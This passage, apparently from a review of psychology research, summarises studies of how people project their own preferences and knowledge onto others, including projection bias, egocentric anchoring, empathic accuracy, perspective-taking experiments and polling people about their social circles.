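| State when choosing | Chose an unhealthy snack, to receive when hungry | Chose an unhealthy snack, to receive after lunch |
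|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Just after lunch | 56% | 26% |

If the workers whose two states matched showed their true preferences, 78% of hungry people and 26% of full people want an unhealthy snack. Workers who had just eaten and were choosing for a hungry day should have reached 78%, but they moved only 30 of the 52 points from 26%. Workers who were hungry and choosing for after lunch should have dropped to 26%, but they moved only 36 points. That puts α roughly between 0.3 and 0.4. Applying the formula just as loosely to the mug prices gives a similar range, 0.35 to 0.46, even though people had years of practice with hunger and none with selling Cornell mugs.

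People also misjudge the effects of slower changes, such as changes in health. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, healthy people rated the quality of life on long-term dialysis at 0.39, while patients rated their own at 0.56. Patients might use the scale differently, but people waiting for a kidney transplant also mispredicted their own quality of life. A year later, those who had not received a transplant rated their lives as better than they had predicted, and those who had received one rated theirs as worse than predicted.

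Such errors can cost money. Suppose a tent will last for 50 days of use, each worth $4 on average, for a total of $200. On a sunny day, a shopper feels that a day's camping is worth $6. If her α is 0.4, she overvalues each day by 40% of the $2 difference, or 80 cents, and will pay up to $240 for the tent. In the rain she may undervalue it by as much, but she can come back and buy it another day. Returning a used tent is harder, so shoppers who make these errors buy too many tents overall.

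Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that using one weight for every state is too simple, since a person may predict thirst better than addiction. They also mention a possible exception to the rule that people correctly predict the direction in which their preferences will change. People expect to get used to noise but often find it more irritating with time. The basic model also leaves out self-knowledge, such as some people's awareness that they should not shop for food on an empty stomach.

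A person is more like herself next week than like anyone else, since her character, memories and most of her opinions will be the same. If she still mispredicts what she will want, differences between people cannot be the reason. Heal and Goldman answered Dennett by saying that simulation works between people who are relevantly similar. But a woman who has just eaten is not relevantly similar even to herself before lunch when she predicts appetite, because her hunger has changed.

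### Tired and fresh workers

People may make these errors simply because they don't know what the other state is like, so testing that explanation requires people who do. *Failures in Forecasting* (Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2023) recruited 1,566 people online to count how often a symbol appeared in a grid, a dull task that took about 75 seconds a round. After either five or 20 rounds, one group, the workers, stated how many more rounds they would do for a bonus. The paper reports their answers as rounds per dollar, because the bonus was $2 for fresh workers and $3 for tired ones. Another group, the predictors, did 20 rounds themselves and guessed the workers' answers, earning 50 cents for each close guess.

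| | Rounds per dollar, fresh workers | Rounds per dollar, tired workers |
|---|---|---|
| What workers said they would do | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| Fresh predictors' guess | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| Tired predictors' guess | 8.4 | 6.7 |

Predictors were accurate on average about workers who were as fresh or as tired as they were. Fresh predictors overestimated tired workers' willingness to work by 50%, and tired predictors underestimated fresh workers' willingness by 21%. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch attribute more than half of the 50% not to projection but to fresh predictors not yet knowing how tiring the task would become.

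Tired predictors misjudged fresh workers even though they had been fresh themselves about 15 minutes earlier. One group of predictors guessed fresh workers' willingness after five rounds and again after 20. Their early guesses were accurate, but once they were tired they lowered them by 19%, and the number of guesses close enough to earn the bonus fell by about a quarter. They would have earned more by repeating their first answers. Someone using her own response as evidence, as Dawes recommended, would have used the response she gave when she was fresh.

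Predictors who had already made one guess do not fit this pattern. While fresh, they had guessed how much tired workers would do, and had guessed high. When they were tired and guessed how much fresh workers would do, they said 11.2, slightly above the true figure. The 8.4 in the table comes from predictors who had made no earlier guess. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch suspect that those who had guessed before stayed close to their earlier figure, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

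They also asked fresh workers to predict their own willingness once they were tired. These workers overestimated it by about 30%, compared with 50% for workers predicting other people's willingness. This pattern would fit people misjudging themselves and then making a further error when judging others, but different people made the two sets of predictions, and the researchers treat the comparison as suggestive.

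### When one's own tastes matter less

Lasting tastes could also mislead people about what others want, which would matter in markets where people judge a product by its popularity. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rosato (2024), in *Quality is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine two people learning how many others have joined a new fitness programme. Inês loves exercise and assumes that most people do, so she finds the number disappointing and concludes that the programme is not very good. Peter dislikes exercise, is impressed that so many people joined, and overrates the programme. In their model, a seller who understands this starts with a high price, because later customers who see people paying it will overestimate the product's quality, and then lowers the price to sell to too many of them. The model shows what would follow if people project their tastes, but gives little evidence of how strongly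 they do so.

Experimental evidence on whether people project their own tastes onto others is mixed. Gagnon-Bartsch's *Heterogeneous Tastes and Social (Mis)Learning* reports two experiments in which people learned from the choices of others whose tastes might differ from their own. Their conclusions were consistent with overestimating how likely others were to share their tastes, and information about others' tastes did not remove the bias.

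In a series of gift-giving experiments, by contrast, the giver's own desires had little effect. Participants who liked a gift did expect the recipient to be more pleased with it. If givers were relying on their own tastes because they had nothing better to go on, this tendency should have been stronger when it was unclear whether a gift suited the recipient, and when the recipient resembled the giver. It was no stronger in the first case and not reliably stronger in the second. In another task, the recipient's preferred gift was ethically controversial. Givers who objected to it were slightly more inclined to choose something else, but the difference could have been due to chance. Only the relative price of the gifts had a consistent effect.

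Unlike the students with mugs, these givers had some information about what the recipient liked and did not have to imagine being in a different state. These advantages may be enough to explain the difference, although the people in Gagnon-Bartsch's experiments also had information about others' tastes and were still biased.

In a third task, givers chose a gift's colour from a continuous range, with clues to the recipient's favourite. Their choices did not lean towards their own favourite colour, but they took longer to decide when the recipient's taste differed from theirs.

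## How people correct for their own point of view

The gift-givers who took longer when the recipient's favourite colour differed from their own may have thought of their own favourite first and needed time to adjust away from it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring and adjustment in 1974 as a general way of estimating unknown quantities. Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) argued in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* that people work out another person's point of view in the same way, and tested the idea in five experiments.

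### Stopping at the first plausible answer

In their model, a person starts with her own view and stops there unless she has some reason to think the other person sees things differently. If she does, she moves her estimate a little way from her own view and checks whether it is plausible. She keeps adjusting in this way until the estimate is plausible.

Suppose a woman has learned that a piece of music played backwards sounds like a sentence, and now hears the sentence clearly, while a man hears only noise. Each estimates how many of 100 people who know nothing about the sentence would hear it, and both think any figure from 20 to 50 is plausible. The woman starts at 100, comes down in steps of ten, and stops at 50, the first plausible figure she reaches. The man starts at 0, goes up, and stops at 20 for the same reason. If every figure in that range is equally likely, both should say 35.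 Their estimates are 30 points apart, and each is 15 points too close to the person's own experience.

The error grows with the range of estimates that people find plausible. If both people thought that anything from 10 to 60 was plausible, the one adjusting downward would stop at 60 and the one adjusting upward would stop at 10. If they were sure of the figure, both would keep adjusting until they reached it. Dawes's reasoning also justifies a larger gap between estimates when people know less about others. But the woman's experience doesn't justify any gap, because someone told her what to listen for.

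Stopping early can still be sensible, even if it leaves a person's estimate too close to her own view, because each further step takes effort and may improve the estimate very little. *A Rational Perspective on Anchoring-and-Adjustment* models this trade-off mathematically and uses the model to explain ten findings about anchoring. One is that rewards for accuracy affect the bias differently depending on whether people think of the starting point themselves or someone else supplies it.

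### Five experiments

In the first experiment, 70 students in Chicago read 12 stories about a man called Tom, each followed by a recording of a message he had left on a friend's answering machine. In one message, he said of a comedian, "you have to see him yourself to believe how hilarious he really is". Some students had read that Tom loved the comedian's show and others that he hated it. Thirty students said whether Tom was being sarcastic, and the other 40 said whether the friend, who did not know Tom's opinion of the show, would think he was.

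Epley and colleagues scored "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0 and "no" as −1. Students judging what Tom meant averaged 0.61 when he had had a bad time and −0.52 when he had had a good one, a gap of 1.13. Students predicting the friend's interpretation averaged 0.34 and −0.27, a gap of 0.61. The friend hears the same recording either way, so the second gap should have been zero. The students allowed for the friend's ignorance, but this removed less than half of the difference. That fits the model, but it would fit equally well if people took a weighted average of what they knew and what the friend knew, with a weight like the w in the formula for the curse of knowledge.

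In the next experiment, another 96 students predicted the friend's interpretation, half at their own pace and half within three seconds. Among hurried students, 66% expected the friend to hear sarcasm when Tom's experience had been bad and 28% when it had been good. Among unhurried students, the figures were 50% and 45%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Hurried students also took longer to answer that the friend would interpret the message differently from them (1,013 milliseconds) than to answer that the friend would agree (820).

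Offering money for accuracy also helped. At the University of British Columbia, 61 students tasted Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, and estimated what percentage of people who had not been told could tell them apart. Most were sure they could taste the difference themselves. The average estimate was 64.8%, but 54.4% among students who could win a $50 voucher for the most accurate answer. In a separate test, people who had not been told were right half the time, no better than guessing.

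In the mug study by Van Boven and colleagues, paying students for close estimates made no reliable difference, probably because buyers cannot learn how it feels to own a mug by thinking about it more. With the colas, a little more thought leads to the right answer, since anyone can see that guessers will be right half the time.

The fourth experiment used the chorus of Queen's "Another One Bites the Dust" played backwards. People who know what to expect hear "It's fun to smoke marijuana". Of 53 Cornell students, nearly all of those who knew the phrase in advance heard it, and none of the others did. The students then estimated how many of their peers would hear it without help, while either nodding or shaking their heads. Earlier research had suggested that nodding makes people readier to accept an idea. If so, nodders should stop adjusting sooner. Students who had known the phrase estimated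 55% when nodding and 44% when shaking their heads, while the others estimated 16% when nodding and 28% when shaking. This pattern fits the model's prediction, but neither difference was reliable by itself, so this is the weakest evidence from the five experiments.

The last experiment tested the rule for stopping. Seventy-eight Harvard students read Tom's messages as e-mails and estimated how many of 100 readers would think each one sincere. Half gave a single number, and the other half gave the lowest and highest numbers they found plausible. In each half, some students had only three seconds to respond.

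| What the student knew | Time | Single answer (%) | Lowest plausible (%) | Highest plausible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom had a bad time | No limit | 61 | 59 | 73 |
| Tom had a good time | No limit | 78 | 64 | 78 |
| Tom had a bad time | 3 seconds | 44 | 59 | 73 |
| Tom had a good time | 3 seconds | 83 | 65 | 78 |

Without a time limit, the midpoints of the two ranges were five percentage points apart, at 66% and 71%, but the single answers were 17 points apart. Each answer was at the end of the range nearer to what the student knew about Tom. Epley and colleagues argue that if the students had taken a weighted average, their answers would have been near the middle of the ranges, because the same weights would also have shifted the ends.

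This is the paper's best evidence for the stopping rule, though it has weaknesses. Hurrying pushed the single answers outside the plausible range but did not change the ranges. Epley and colleagues concluded that people who give a range are not adjusting from their own view. If the two tasks use different mental processes, students giving a single answer may not have had the same ranges in mind. The groups were also small, with about 20 students each.

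People sometimes report adjusting an initial estimate. In an earlier experiment by Gilovich and colleagues, students wearing an embarrassing T-shirt estimated how many people in the room could say who was pictured on it. Of these students, 73% said they had first considered a different number, and 72% of those said that number was higher.

### Objects the speaker cannot see

Eye movements show more directly which point of view people start from. *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (Keysar, Barr and colleagues, 2000) used what psychologists now call the director task. A participant sits facing a "director", who secretly works for the researchers, with a grid of 16 compartments between them. The participant can see into all the compartments, but a few are closed at the back, so the director cannot see into them. The director then tells the participant which objects to move.

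One grid held three candles of different sizes, with the smallest in a compartment the director could not see into. So when the director asked for "the small candle", he had to mean the middle-sized one. For comparison, other participants saw the same grid with a toy monkey in place of the hidden candle.

The 20 participants in the first experiment looked at the hidden object for an average of 420 milliseconds when it fitted the director's words and 178 milliseconds when it did not. They first looked at the hidden candle, or its equivalent in other grids, over half a second before they first looked at the right one. The median time they took to settle on the right object rose from about 2.1 to 2.8 seconds when the hidden object fitted the director's words. They reached for the hidden object in 23% of trials and moved it in 17%.

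In a second experiment, Keysar and colleagues tested whether participants had forgotten which objects the director could see. They had 40 participants put the hidden objects in place themselves, in compartments that stayed the same throughout. The participants still reached for the hidden object in 20% of trials.

Participants in both experiments moved the correct object most of the time, so they did use what they knew about the director's view. In 2004 Epley, Carey Morewedge and Keysar ran a similar task with children and adults. The two groups were equally quick to look at the hidden object, but adults were faster to look away from it to the correct one. People seem to get better at correcting their first reaction as they grow up, while the reaction itself changes little.

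### Longer answers for larger differences

If people adjust step by step from their own view, estimates further from it should take longer. Tamir and Mitchell (2013) ran three studies, reported in *Anchoring and adjustment during social inferences*, in which people judged the attitudes of someone similar or dissimilar to them and reported their own. The more the two answers differed, the longer the judgment took, but only when the other person was similar.

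*Testing the similarity-projection hypothesis using the reaction time paradigm* reports three further studies, with different tasks and different people to judge. Two found the same pattern, but in the third, people also took longer over larger differences when the other person was dissimilar. The researchers suggest that people may start from themselves whenever they know little about someone, however similar that person seems.

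Rodríguez Aramendía, Esposito and Kaplan (2025), in *Social knowledge about others is anchored to self-knowledge in the hippocampal formation*, looked for evidence in the brain that people start from themselves when judging others. Twenty participants rated how likely they were to do everyday things such as eating spicy food or cycling to work. They also rated two fictitious people and two groups, city dwellers and people from rural areas. Participants took longer to give ratings that were further from their own, for both individuals and groups.

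In the scanner, participants then learned how a stranger's preference compared with that of one of the fictitious people, and decided which of two groups the stranger was closer to. They did not need their own ratings for this, but activity patterns in the hippocampal formation, which is important for memory and navigation, still reflected how far the groups' ratings were from the participant's own. So did patterns in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain.

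People therefore seem to compare others with themselves even when the task does not require it. These comparisons need not produce errors, and because the individuals were invented, nobody could check whether participants had rated them as too similar to themselves. Brain patterns of this kind also do not show whether people thought of their own preferences first, and the sample of 20 was small.

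The longer response times have another explanation. In a drift-diffusion model, a person gathers evidence for two answers and responds when one is far enough ahead. Someone who loves spicy food but knows that her friend dislikes it has evidence for both answers, so she takes longer to decide what her friend would like, even if she never started from her own taste. *Applying the DDM*, an introduction to these models for social psychologists, discusses the response-time evidence for anchoring and adjustment. According to *Model comparison to dual-process accounts*, the distinctive claim of anchoring and adjustment is that people's own view dominates at first and is corrected later.

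Epley and colleagues' results for hurried students give some support to that claim. Hurrying moved the students' answers away from 50%, from 50% to 66% and from 45% to 28%. If it had only meant gathering less evidence, their answers should have become more random and moved towards 50%. However, a single process that started with a lean towards one's own answer would produce the same result.

Anchoring and adjustment is also in some doubt as a general theory of estimation. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust step by step in one direction away from an anchor. The paper is about anchoring in general rather than perspective taking, but its finding is a reason to repeat the 2004 experiments with larger samples.

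### Rival accounts

Some researchers accept that people's own knowledge gets in the way but doubt that they start from it. *Visual-World Studies of Perspective Taking*, a review by Dale Barr, points out that eye tracking lets researchers watch people interpret a sentence without affecting how they do it. Barr, who had worked on the director task, used eye tracking in 2008 experiments where listeners searched for an object such as a bucket in a display that also contained a buckle. Before they heard the word, listeners looked more at objects that the speaker knew about, so they expected the speaker to mention one of those. But once they heard the beginning of "bucket", a buckle that only they knew about distracted them as much as one the speaker also knew about.

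On this account, listeners begin with the right expectation about the speaker, but their private knowledge still interferes with their understanding. A word brings to mind everything that fits it, and listeners may not fully correct for this afterwards. The second director experiment gives the account some support, because in the five seconds before the key instruction, participants looked more often at objects the director could see.

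Others think that listeners use both points of view from the start. Tanenhaus (2011), in *Common ground and perspective-taking in real-time language processing*, acknowledged striking experimental support for the objection that keeping track of what someone else knows takes too much memory and computation for rapid conversation. But in the director task, the hidden object fitted the words better than the correct one did, since the smallest candle is the best match for "the small candle". A listener who considered both the words and the director's view might well look at it first. Joy Hanna, Tanenhaus and John Trueswell removed this advantage in 2003 by making the hidden object identical to the visible one. The hidden object still distracted listeners, but they were always more likely to look at the one the speaker knew about.

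Barr replies that listeners were already looking more at the shared objects before the word came, so counting their looks afterwards does not show what effect the word had. To decide between the accounts, researchers need to compare how much looks at each object increase once the word begins. If the increase is as large for private objects as for shared ones, Barr is right. If it is smaller for private objects from the first moment, listeners are using both points of view. Either result would count against the idea that listeners begin with their own view alone. But all of this happens within a second or two of hearing a word, and people may estimate a stranger's opinions in a different way.

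In 2004, Daniel Ames argued that people switch between projection and stereotypes depending on how similar they think the other person is to them. A cook who thinks her guests are like her will use her own taste to predict whether they will like tripe. If they seem very different, she will rely mostly on what she believes about people of their kind.

Epley and colleagues accept a limit on their model. They suggest that a logger asked about environmentalists probably does not start from his own opinions. People in disputes tend to overestimate how far their views are from the other side's, whereas adjusting too little from their own opinions would make them underestimate the distance.

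Tamir and Mitchell found signs of adjustment only in judgments of similar people, which fits Ames's account, but the later study found the same signs for dissimilar people, which does not. The question is hard to settle because people usually know more about those who resemble them, so the effects of similarity and information are hard to separate. A better test would be to describe a similar stranger and a dissimilar one in equal detail, and then vary the amount of detail. If Ames is right, similarity should determine how much people project. If the later study's explanation is right, projection should depend mostly on how little people know. The two ideas can also be combined, with people first choosing either themselves or a stereotype as a starting point and then adjusting from it.

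### Feedback

More time and a reward for accuracy both reduced the bias in Epley and colleagues' experiments. Warnings and feedback did little to reduce it in Krueger and Clement's consensus estimates, and feedback helped mug buyers' agents only with the object they had learned about. In *Lifting the curse of knowing*, Damen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues (2021) tried two kinds of feedback in the task with Tom's voicemails. In earlier work, they had asked participants what Tom's friend knew and corrected wrong answers, but participants still expected the friend to detect the sarcasm.

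This time, 142 students rated how the friend would take each of 12 messages, from 1 (definitely as sincere) to 7 (definitely as sarcastic). One group then learned how wrong they had been. Another read what the friend did next, such as hurrying home to look for her dancing shoes because Tom seemed to have enjoyed a dance class. A third group read something irrelevant. Everyone then rated the same message again. The first two columns of figures are for stories in which Tom was being sarcastic. The last column is the difference between the second ratings for those stories and for stories in which he was sincere.

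| Feedback | First rating | Second rating | Sarcastic minus sincere stories, second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.34 | 3.84 | 0.64 |
| How wrong the rating was | 2.68 | 1.80 | 0.42 |
| What the friend did next | 3.91 | 1.58 | 0.00 |

Damen and colleagues conclude that reading about the friend's reaction removed the curse of knowledge, while learning how wrong they were only made students more accurate. This is true of the second ratings, but by then students who had read about the reaction no longer had to predict it. Their first ratings of new stories were not reliably better than those of students who received no feedback. In a second experiment, another group gave only one rating, after reading about the reaction. They did equally well, but they too already knew the answer.

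The students who learned how wrong they were got better at rating new stories. But the right answer was always "sincere", so they could have improved by noticing this, without getting any better at imagining what the friend knew. They still rated the two kinds of story differently, which suggests that what they knew about Tom continued to influence them.

### Practice at seeing from elsewhere

Practice has most clearly affected judgments about what another person sees. In *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking*, Samuel, Cole and colleagues (2025) showed participants a grid of four squares containing two digits, with a cartoon figure at one side. Participants had to find the digit that the figure would see as, for example, a 6, when the other digit might look like a 9 from the figure's side. They then pressed the button for that digit's position in the grid,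 either from their own point of view or from the figure's.

In the first experiment, with 34 participants, people who began with their own positions were 206 milliseconds faster with those than with the figure's. People who began with the figure's positions were not faster with their own. In the second experiment, with 36 participants, people who began with their own positions were 482 milliseconds faster with those. People who began with the figure's positions were again not faster with their own, and when the two digits had the same shape, as a 6 and a 9 do, they were 253 milliseconds faster with the figure's.

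In the third experiment, the instruction changed from trial to trial. The 67 participants were equally fast with both kinds of position but more accurate with the figure's (a median of 90% against 72%). The researchers excluded another 43 people who made too many errors.

The fourth experiment replaced the digits with a square and a cross, which look the same from every side. The 34 participants still had to work out positions from the figure's side, but not what anything looked like from there. They were 820 milliseconds faster at judging positions from their own side than from the figure's, whichever they did first. So practice at responding from another position was not enough to remove the bias, which went away only when participants had to work out what the figure saw.

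The advantage of one's own view disappeared largely because people became slower at using it, rather than better at taking the figure's view. People who started with the figure's positions were slower on their own positions than people who started with those, by 515 milliseconds in the first experiment and 292 in the second.

Having a real person to think about may also help. Samuel, Frohnwieser and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced egocentric bias when perspective-taking compared with working from rules*, asked 45 people to judge the colour of a disc as it would look through a blue filter. When the filtered disc was out of sight, the 22 people who worked alone chose colours too close to the disc's true colour, by about one step on a 24-step scale. The other 23 judged what someone in the same room was seeing through the filter, and did not show this bias. The researchers had expected the opposite,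 because in some versions of the director task people make more errors when they think about a person's view than when they follow an equivalent rule. They suggest that people may have more practice at imagining what others see than at working out what filters do.

### From seeing to believing and wanting

The 2025 team warn that their tasks were artificial and leave open whether practice would have similar effects on beliefs, preferences or emotions. Thorsten Erle and colleagues found some evidence of a connection when they had people judge left and right from someone else's position. Afterwards, participants moved their answers to trivia questions closer to that person's and trusted the person more. This shows that they became more like the other person, but it doesn't show that they could predict that person better.

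Practice may also help less with beliefs and preferences. In a visual task, people know exactly how the other person's position differs from theirs and can work out the right answer from that. The director's view of the candles, for example, depends only on which compartments are closed. Tom's friend is harder to predict, because students know what she has not heard but still have to guess how an ambiguous message sounds to her. With tastes and feelings, people may not know how far to adjust from their own view, or even in which direction.

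Giving people more time, money or practice to adjust away from their own view helps only if they adjust in the right direction. In Van Boven and colleagues' dancing experiment, people who faced the real choice would have judged others more accurately if they had not adjusted at all.

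## How accurate people are about one another

An estimate can be biased towards the estimator's own view and still be the best one available. Suppose a cook guesses how hot each of ten guests likes a curry, on a scale from 1 to 10. If she goes by her own taste, all her guesses are one point too high. If she goes by the guests' ages, half her guesses are three points too high and half are three points too low. The second method has no egocentric bias, because the errors cancel out, but the first is more accurate for each guest.

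Many studies of egocentric bias cannot show how accurate people are in this sense. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, point out that researchers usually choose situations in which they already know that two sides differ, such as buyers and sellers or Republicans and Democrats. There, anything that makes people rely less on themselves will improve their guesses, even if they have learned nothing about the other side. Eyal and colleagues compare this to getting someone to stop calling tails on a two-headed coin. When people are alike, the same change could make their guesses worse. Schroeder similarly warns that the answer to whether people read minds accurately depends on the standard of comparison and on how researchers calculate accuracy.

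### Guessing what someone was thinking

William Ickes, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Arlington, developed the best-known measure of empathic accuracy. He films two people talking. Each then watches the recording alone, stopping wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling and writing it down. Next, each watches it again, stopping where the other person did, and guesses what the other was thinking or feeling. Judges award points for how closely the guesses match the written reports, and the score is the percentage of available points earned.

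In a common variation, outside observers do the guessing. For *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, Hall and Schmid Mast (2007) recorded students trying to persuade each other which recent films had been most influential. Another 197 students guessed what the people in the clips were thinking or feeling at 16 different moments. When one person had written "BORED!", a guess of bored and uncomfortable earned two points, "calm, just listening" earned one, and interested earned none. On average, the observers scored 6.87 out of 32, or 21%.

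An observer can score 20% by guessing one thought in five exactly or by being half right about two in five, and missing the rest, so the score does not mean that observers got a fifth of the answers right.

In an interview with Adrian Bye (2011), Ickes said that strangers average about 20% accuracy and close friends about 30%, and that married couples do as well as friends or slightly better. People who know only the general theme of a conversation and apply stereotypes score about 5%. The upper limit seems to be around 60%. In *Misunderstanding What Others Think, Believe, Feel, and Want*, Epley quotes Ickes as saying that friends and spouses score up to 35%.

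*Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* describes a 1992 study by Linda Stinson and Ickes in which male friends read each other's thoughts better than male strangers did. The friends were probably using what they knew about each other, since neither similar personalities nor a more involved conversation explained the difference.

Observers also rely heavily on what people say. Hall and Schmid Mast gave some observers the full video and others only the sound, a transcript or silent pictures. Words contributed most to accuracy, followed by tone of voice and then visual cues, which still helped a little. Observers who have access to someone's words are partly being told the answer, so these scores don't measure only how well people predict others from themselves.

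The scores look low partly because the test is hard. Observers have to name a passing thought, such as "Why am I doing this?", that the person may have tried to hide. They are also scored against the person's written report, although people may misremember a thought or leave out an embarrassing one. Effort also affects scores. Ickes told Bye that men in his research did as well as women once he paid them for accuracy.

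### Imagining the other person's point of view

Eyal and colleagues tested whether imagining another person's perspective makes people more accurate about that person. They also described one of eight such tests to each of 336 people, and 68% predicted that participants who imagined the other person's perspective would do better than those who got no special instructions.

The first 15 experiments used photographs and videos of strangers. Participants named the emotion in a face or posture, judged what someone was feeling from the eyes alone, told real smiles from fake ones, or tried to spot lies. Those told to imagine the other person's perspective said they tried harder to do so, and they generally took longer. They were slightly less accurate overall (d = −0.26), though few individual experiments showed a reliable difference.

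Participants without special instructions were good at some of these tasks. In every experiment that showed them faces expressing happiness, sadness, anger or fear, they named the right emotion more than 75% of the time on average, when guessing would have given 25%. But they could not detect lies, and judged 4.9 out of 10 videos correctly. Epley reports that, in an analysis of hundreds of experiments, people told truth from lies 54% of the time.

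In four of the experiments, participants also did Birch and Bloom's task about Vicki's violin. Being told to imagine Vicki's point of view made them less likely to expect her to look in the red container, where only they knew the violin was. In one experiment, the chance they gave it fell from 39% to 28%. The instruction therefore reduced egocentric bias and improved judgment in a task where that bias caused the error, but it did not help people read faces.

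In the next nine experiments, participants made predictions about someone they had met, usually a romantic partner or a stranger they had just talked to briefly. The table gives some results for participants who used whatever strategy they liked. The figures for random guessing assume that every point on the rating scale is equally likely.

| What they predicted | About whom | Correlation with the other person's answers | Exactly right | Right by random guessing | Thought they had right |
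|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for 37 activities | Partner | .64 | 11.9 | 5.3 | 23.6 |
| Agreement with 21 opinions | Partner | .33 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 13.4 |
| Agreement with 21 opinions | Stranger | .07 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| Liking for 18 works of art | Stranger | .35 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 7.6 |

People knew quite well which activities their partners enjoyed, but they knew much less about their partners' opinions and almost nothing about strangers' opinions. They also thought they had about two to three times as many answers exactly right as they did. The scoring was strict, since a prediction of 6 on a seven-point scale counted as wrong if the partner said 7, but participants were estimating their scores by that same standard. With the photographs and videos, people tended to be slightly underconfident instead.

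Imagining the other person's perspective did not help here either. It slightly increased the average distance between prediction and answer, and it made no reliable difference on the other two measures.

In seven of the nine experiments, Eyal and colleagues told another group to assume that the other person saw things exactly as they did. These participants projected much more than those with no instructions (d = 0.64), but their predictions were only slightly less accurate (d = 0.09), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In an experiment with photographed faces, however, participants who consulted their own feelings did reliably worse, perhaps because a viewer's feelings have little to do with those of a stranger in a photograph.

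This result can be reconciled with the evidence that people adjust too little from their own point of view. The task already required people in the comparison group to think about the other person. Telling other participants to try harder gave them no new information, and what they used in place of their own view was no more reliable.

### Asking

The last experiment involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted, on a seven-point scale, how much the other would agree with 20 statements. Some predictors used whatever strategy they liked. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it, and others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

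| Strategy | Average error (points) | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any strategy | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining a day in the partner's life | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about the even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asking about the odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Participants guessing at random would have got 2.85 right, according to Epley. Partners who asked about every statement made errors about 40% smaller than those who used any other strategy, while those who imagined their partner's day made larger errors. The groups were about equally confident, and participants who thought they had done well did not do reliably better than the others.

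People naturally predict an answer better after hearing it. The groups that discussed only half of the statements are more informative, because they were no more accurate than the comparison group on the other half. Five minutes of conversation did not give them a better general understanding of their partners. But Eyal and colleagues chose statements that were unrelated to each other, so knowing one answer was little help in predicting the next. In ordinary conversation, someone who learns that a friend dislikes crowds can also predict how the friend will feel about a festival.

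*Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people judge other minds, also concludes that asking others directly is the most widely effective way to understand them, and that people rarely notice when they are using an effective method.

The couples' answers also show how much partners knew about each other beyond what they could have inferred from themselves. In the group that could use any strategy, the two partners' own opinions differed by 1.77 points on average. Participants would have been wrong by that much if they had copied their own answers, and they were wrong by 1.46 points, so what they knew about how their partners differed from them removed less than a fifth of the error. Participants who imagined their partner's day were wrong by 1.71 points. If they resembled their partners as closely as the first group did, copying their own answers would have been only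 slightly worse.

Other research on couples suggests that self-projection plays a larger role. Harry Davis, Stephen Hoch and Easton Ragsdale argued in 1986 that spouses predict each other's preferences for new products by starting from their own and adjusting. According to Eyal and colleagues, the couples in Hoch's 1987 study would have predicted each other better if they had projected their own views completely. Knowledge of a partner probably helps more for some couples and questions than for others. People can see evidence of a partner's preferences for activities, such as how often the partner plays tennis, but may never have heard the partner's opinion about police tactics.

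### Groups that people know

People tend to judge groups more accurately than individuals. Epley describes an analysis of studies in which people predicted how the other members of a group would rate them on traits such as intelligence and friendliness. The predictions correlated .55 with the group's average rating, but only .13 with the differences between individual members' ratings. People knew fairly well how intelligent their colleagues thought them on average, but had hardly any idea which colleagues rated them higher than others did.

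People also seem to know a good deal about those around them. In *Social Sampling Explains Apparent Biases in Judgments of Social Environments* (2012), Mirta Galesic, Henrik Olsson and Jörg Rieskamp asked a large national sample about the general population. For most characteristics, people seemed to underestimate how well others were doing, and those who were worse off overrated their own standing most. The researchers attributed these errors, and in later work false consensus, to people judging the country by their own social circle, which they may know well even though it is not typical.

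If people do know their own circles, pollsters should be able to use that knowledge. In *Asking about social circles improves election predictions* (2018), Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues asked people how they would vote and how their social contacts would vote. The question about contacts predicted the 2016 US and 2017 French presidential elections better than the question about people's own votes. It also helped to predict how individuals would vote and to explain why some changed their minds at the last minute. *Asking about social circles improves election predictions even with many political parties*, by Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues, extended the method to elections with more options, where friends' intentions should be harder to track. In *Social Sampling for Judgments and Predictions of Societal Trends*, Olsson, Galesic and Bruine de Bruin report that questions about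 social circles also help to predict whether people will get vaccinated.

One likely reason for this success is that each answer contains information about several people, including some who would never answer a poll. Each respondent's circle probably leans towards the respondent's own side, but in a representative sample opposing leanings largely cancel out. The same thing happened when Nelson and Jung averaged the estimates of people who had and had not bought laundry detergent.

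The method can still fail. In the 2020 presidential election, Galesic and Bruine de Bruin found that questions about social circles and expected winners wrongly pointed to a narrow Trump victory in the Electoral College. But when they wrote, with some votes still uncounted, those questions had predicted the margin between Biden and Trump across states with smaller average errors than the traditional questions. *Socializing social sampling models (2023)*, a study of a friendship network of first-year college students, argues that sampling from friends can explain only so much, particularly about why people overestimate bad behaviour. An accurate poll shows only that errors cancel out across many respondents, so it is weaker evidence of how well any one person knows her friends.

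### Responses that nearly everyone shares

Krueger and Clement chose 40 statements, leaving out any that more than 80% or fewer than 20% of people agreed with and any that suggested a personality disorder. The first exclusion makes sense in a study of bias, because if nearly everyone gives the same answer, there are too few dissenters to compare with the rest. But it means their results come from questions on which people are divided, where predicting others from oneself is least likely to work.

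It is possible to calculate how much this matters. Suppose a share p of a group gives one response to a question and the rest give the other. A member of the group predicts that another member, picked at random, will respond as she does. She is right if both give the first response or both give the second, so her chance of being right is

p² + (1 − p)²

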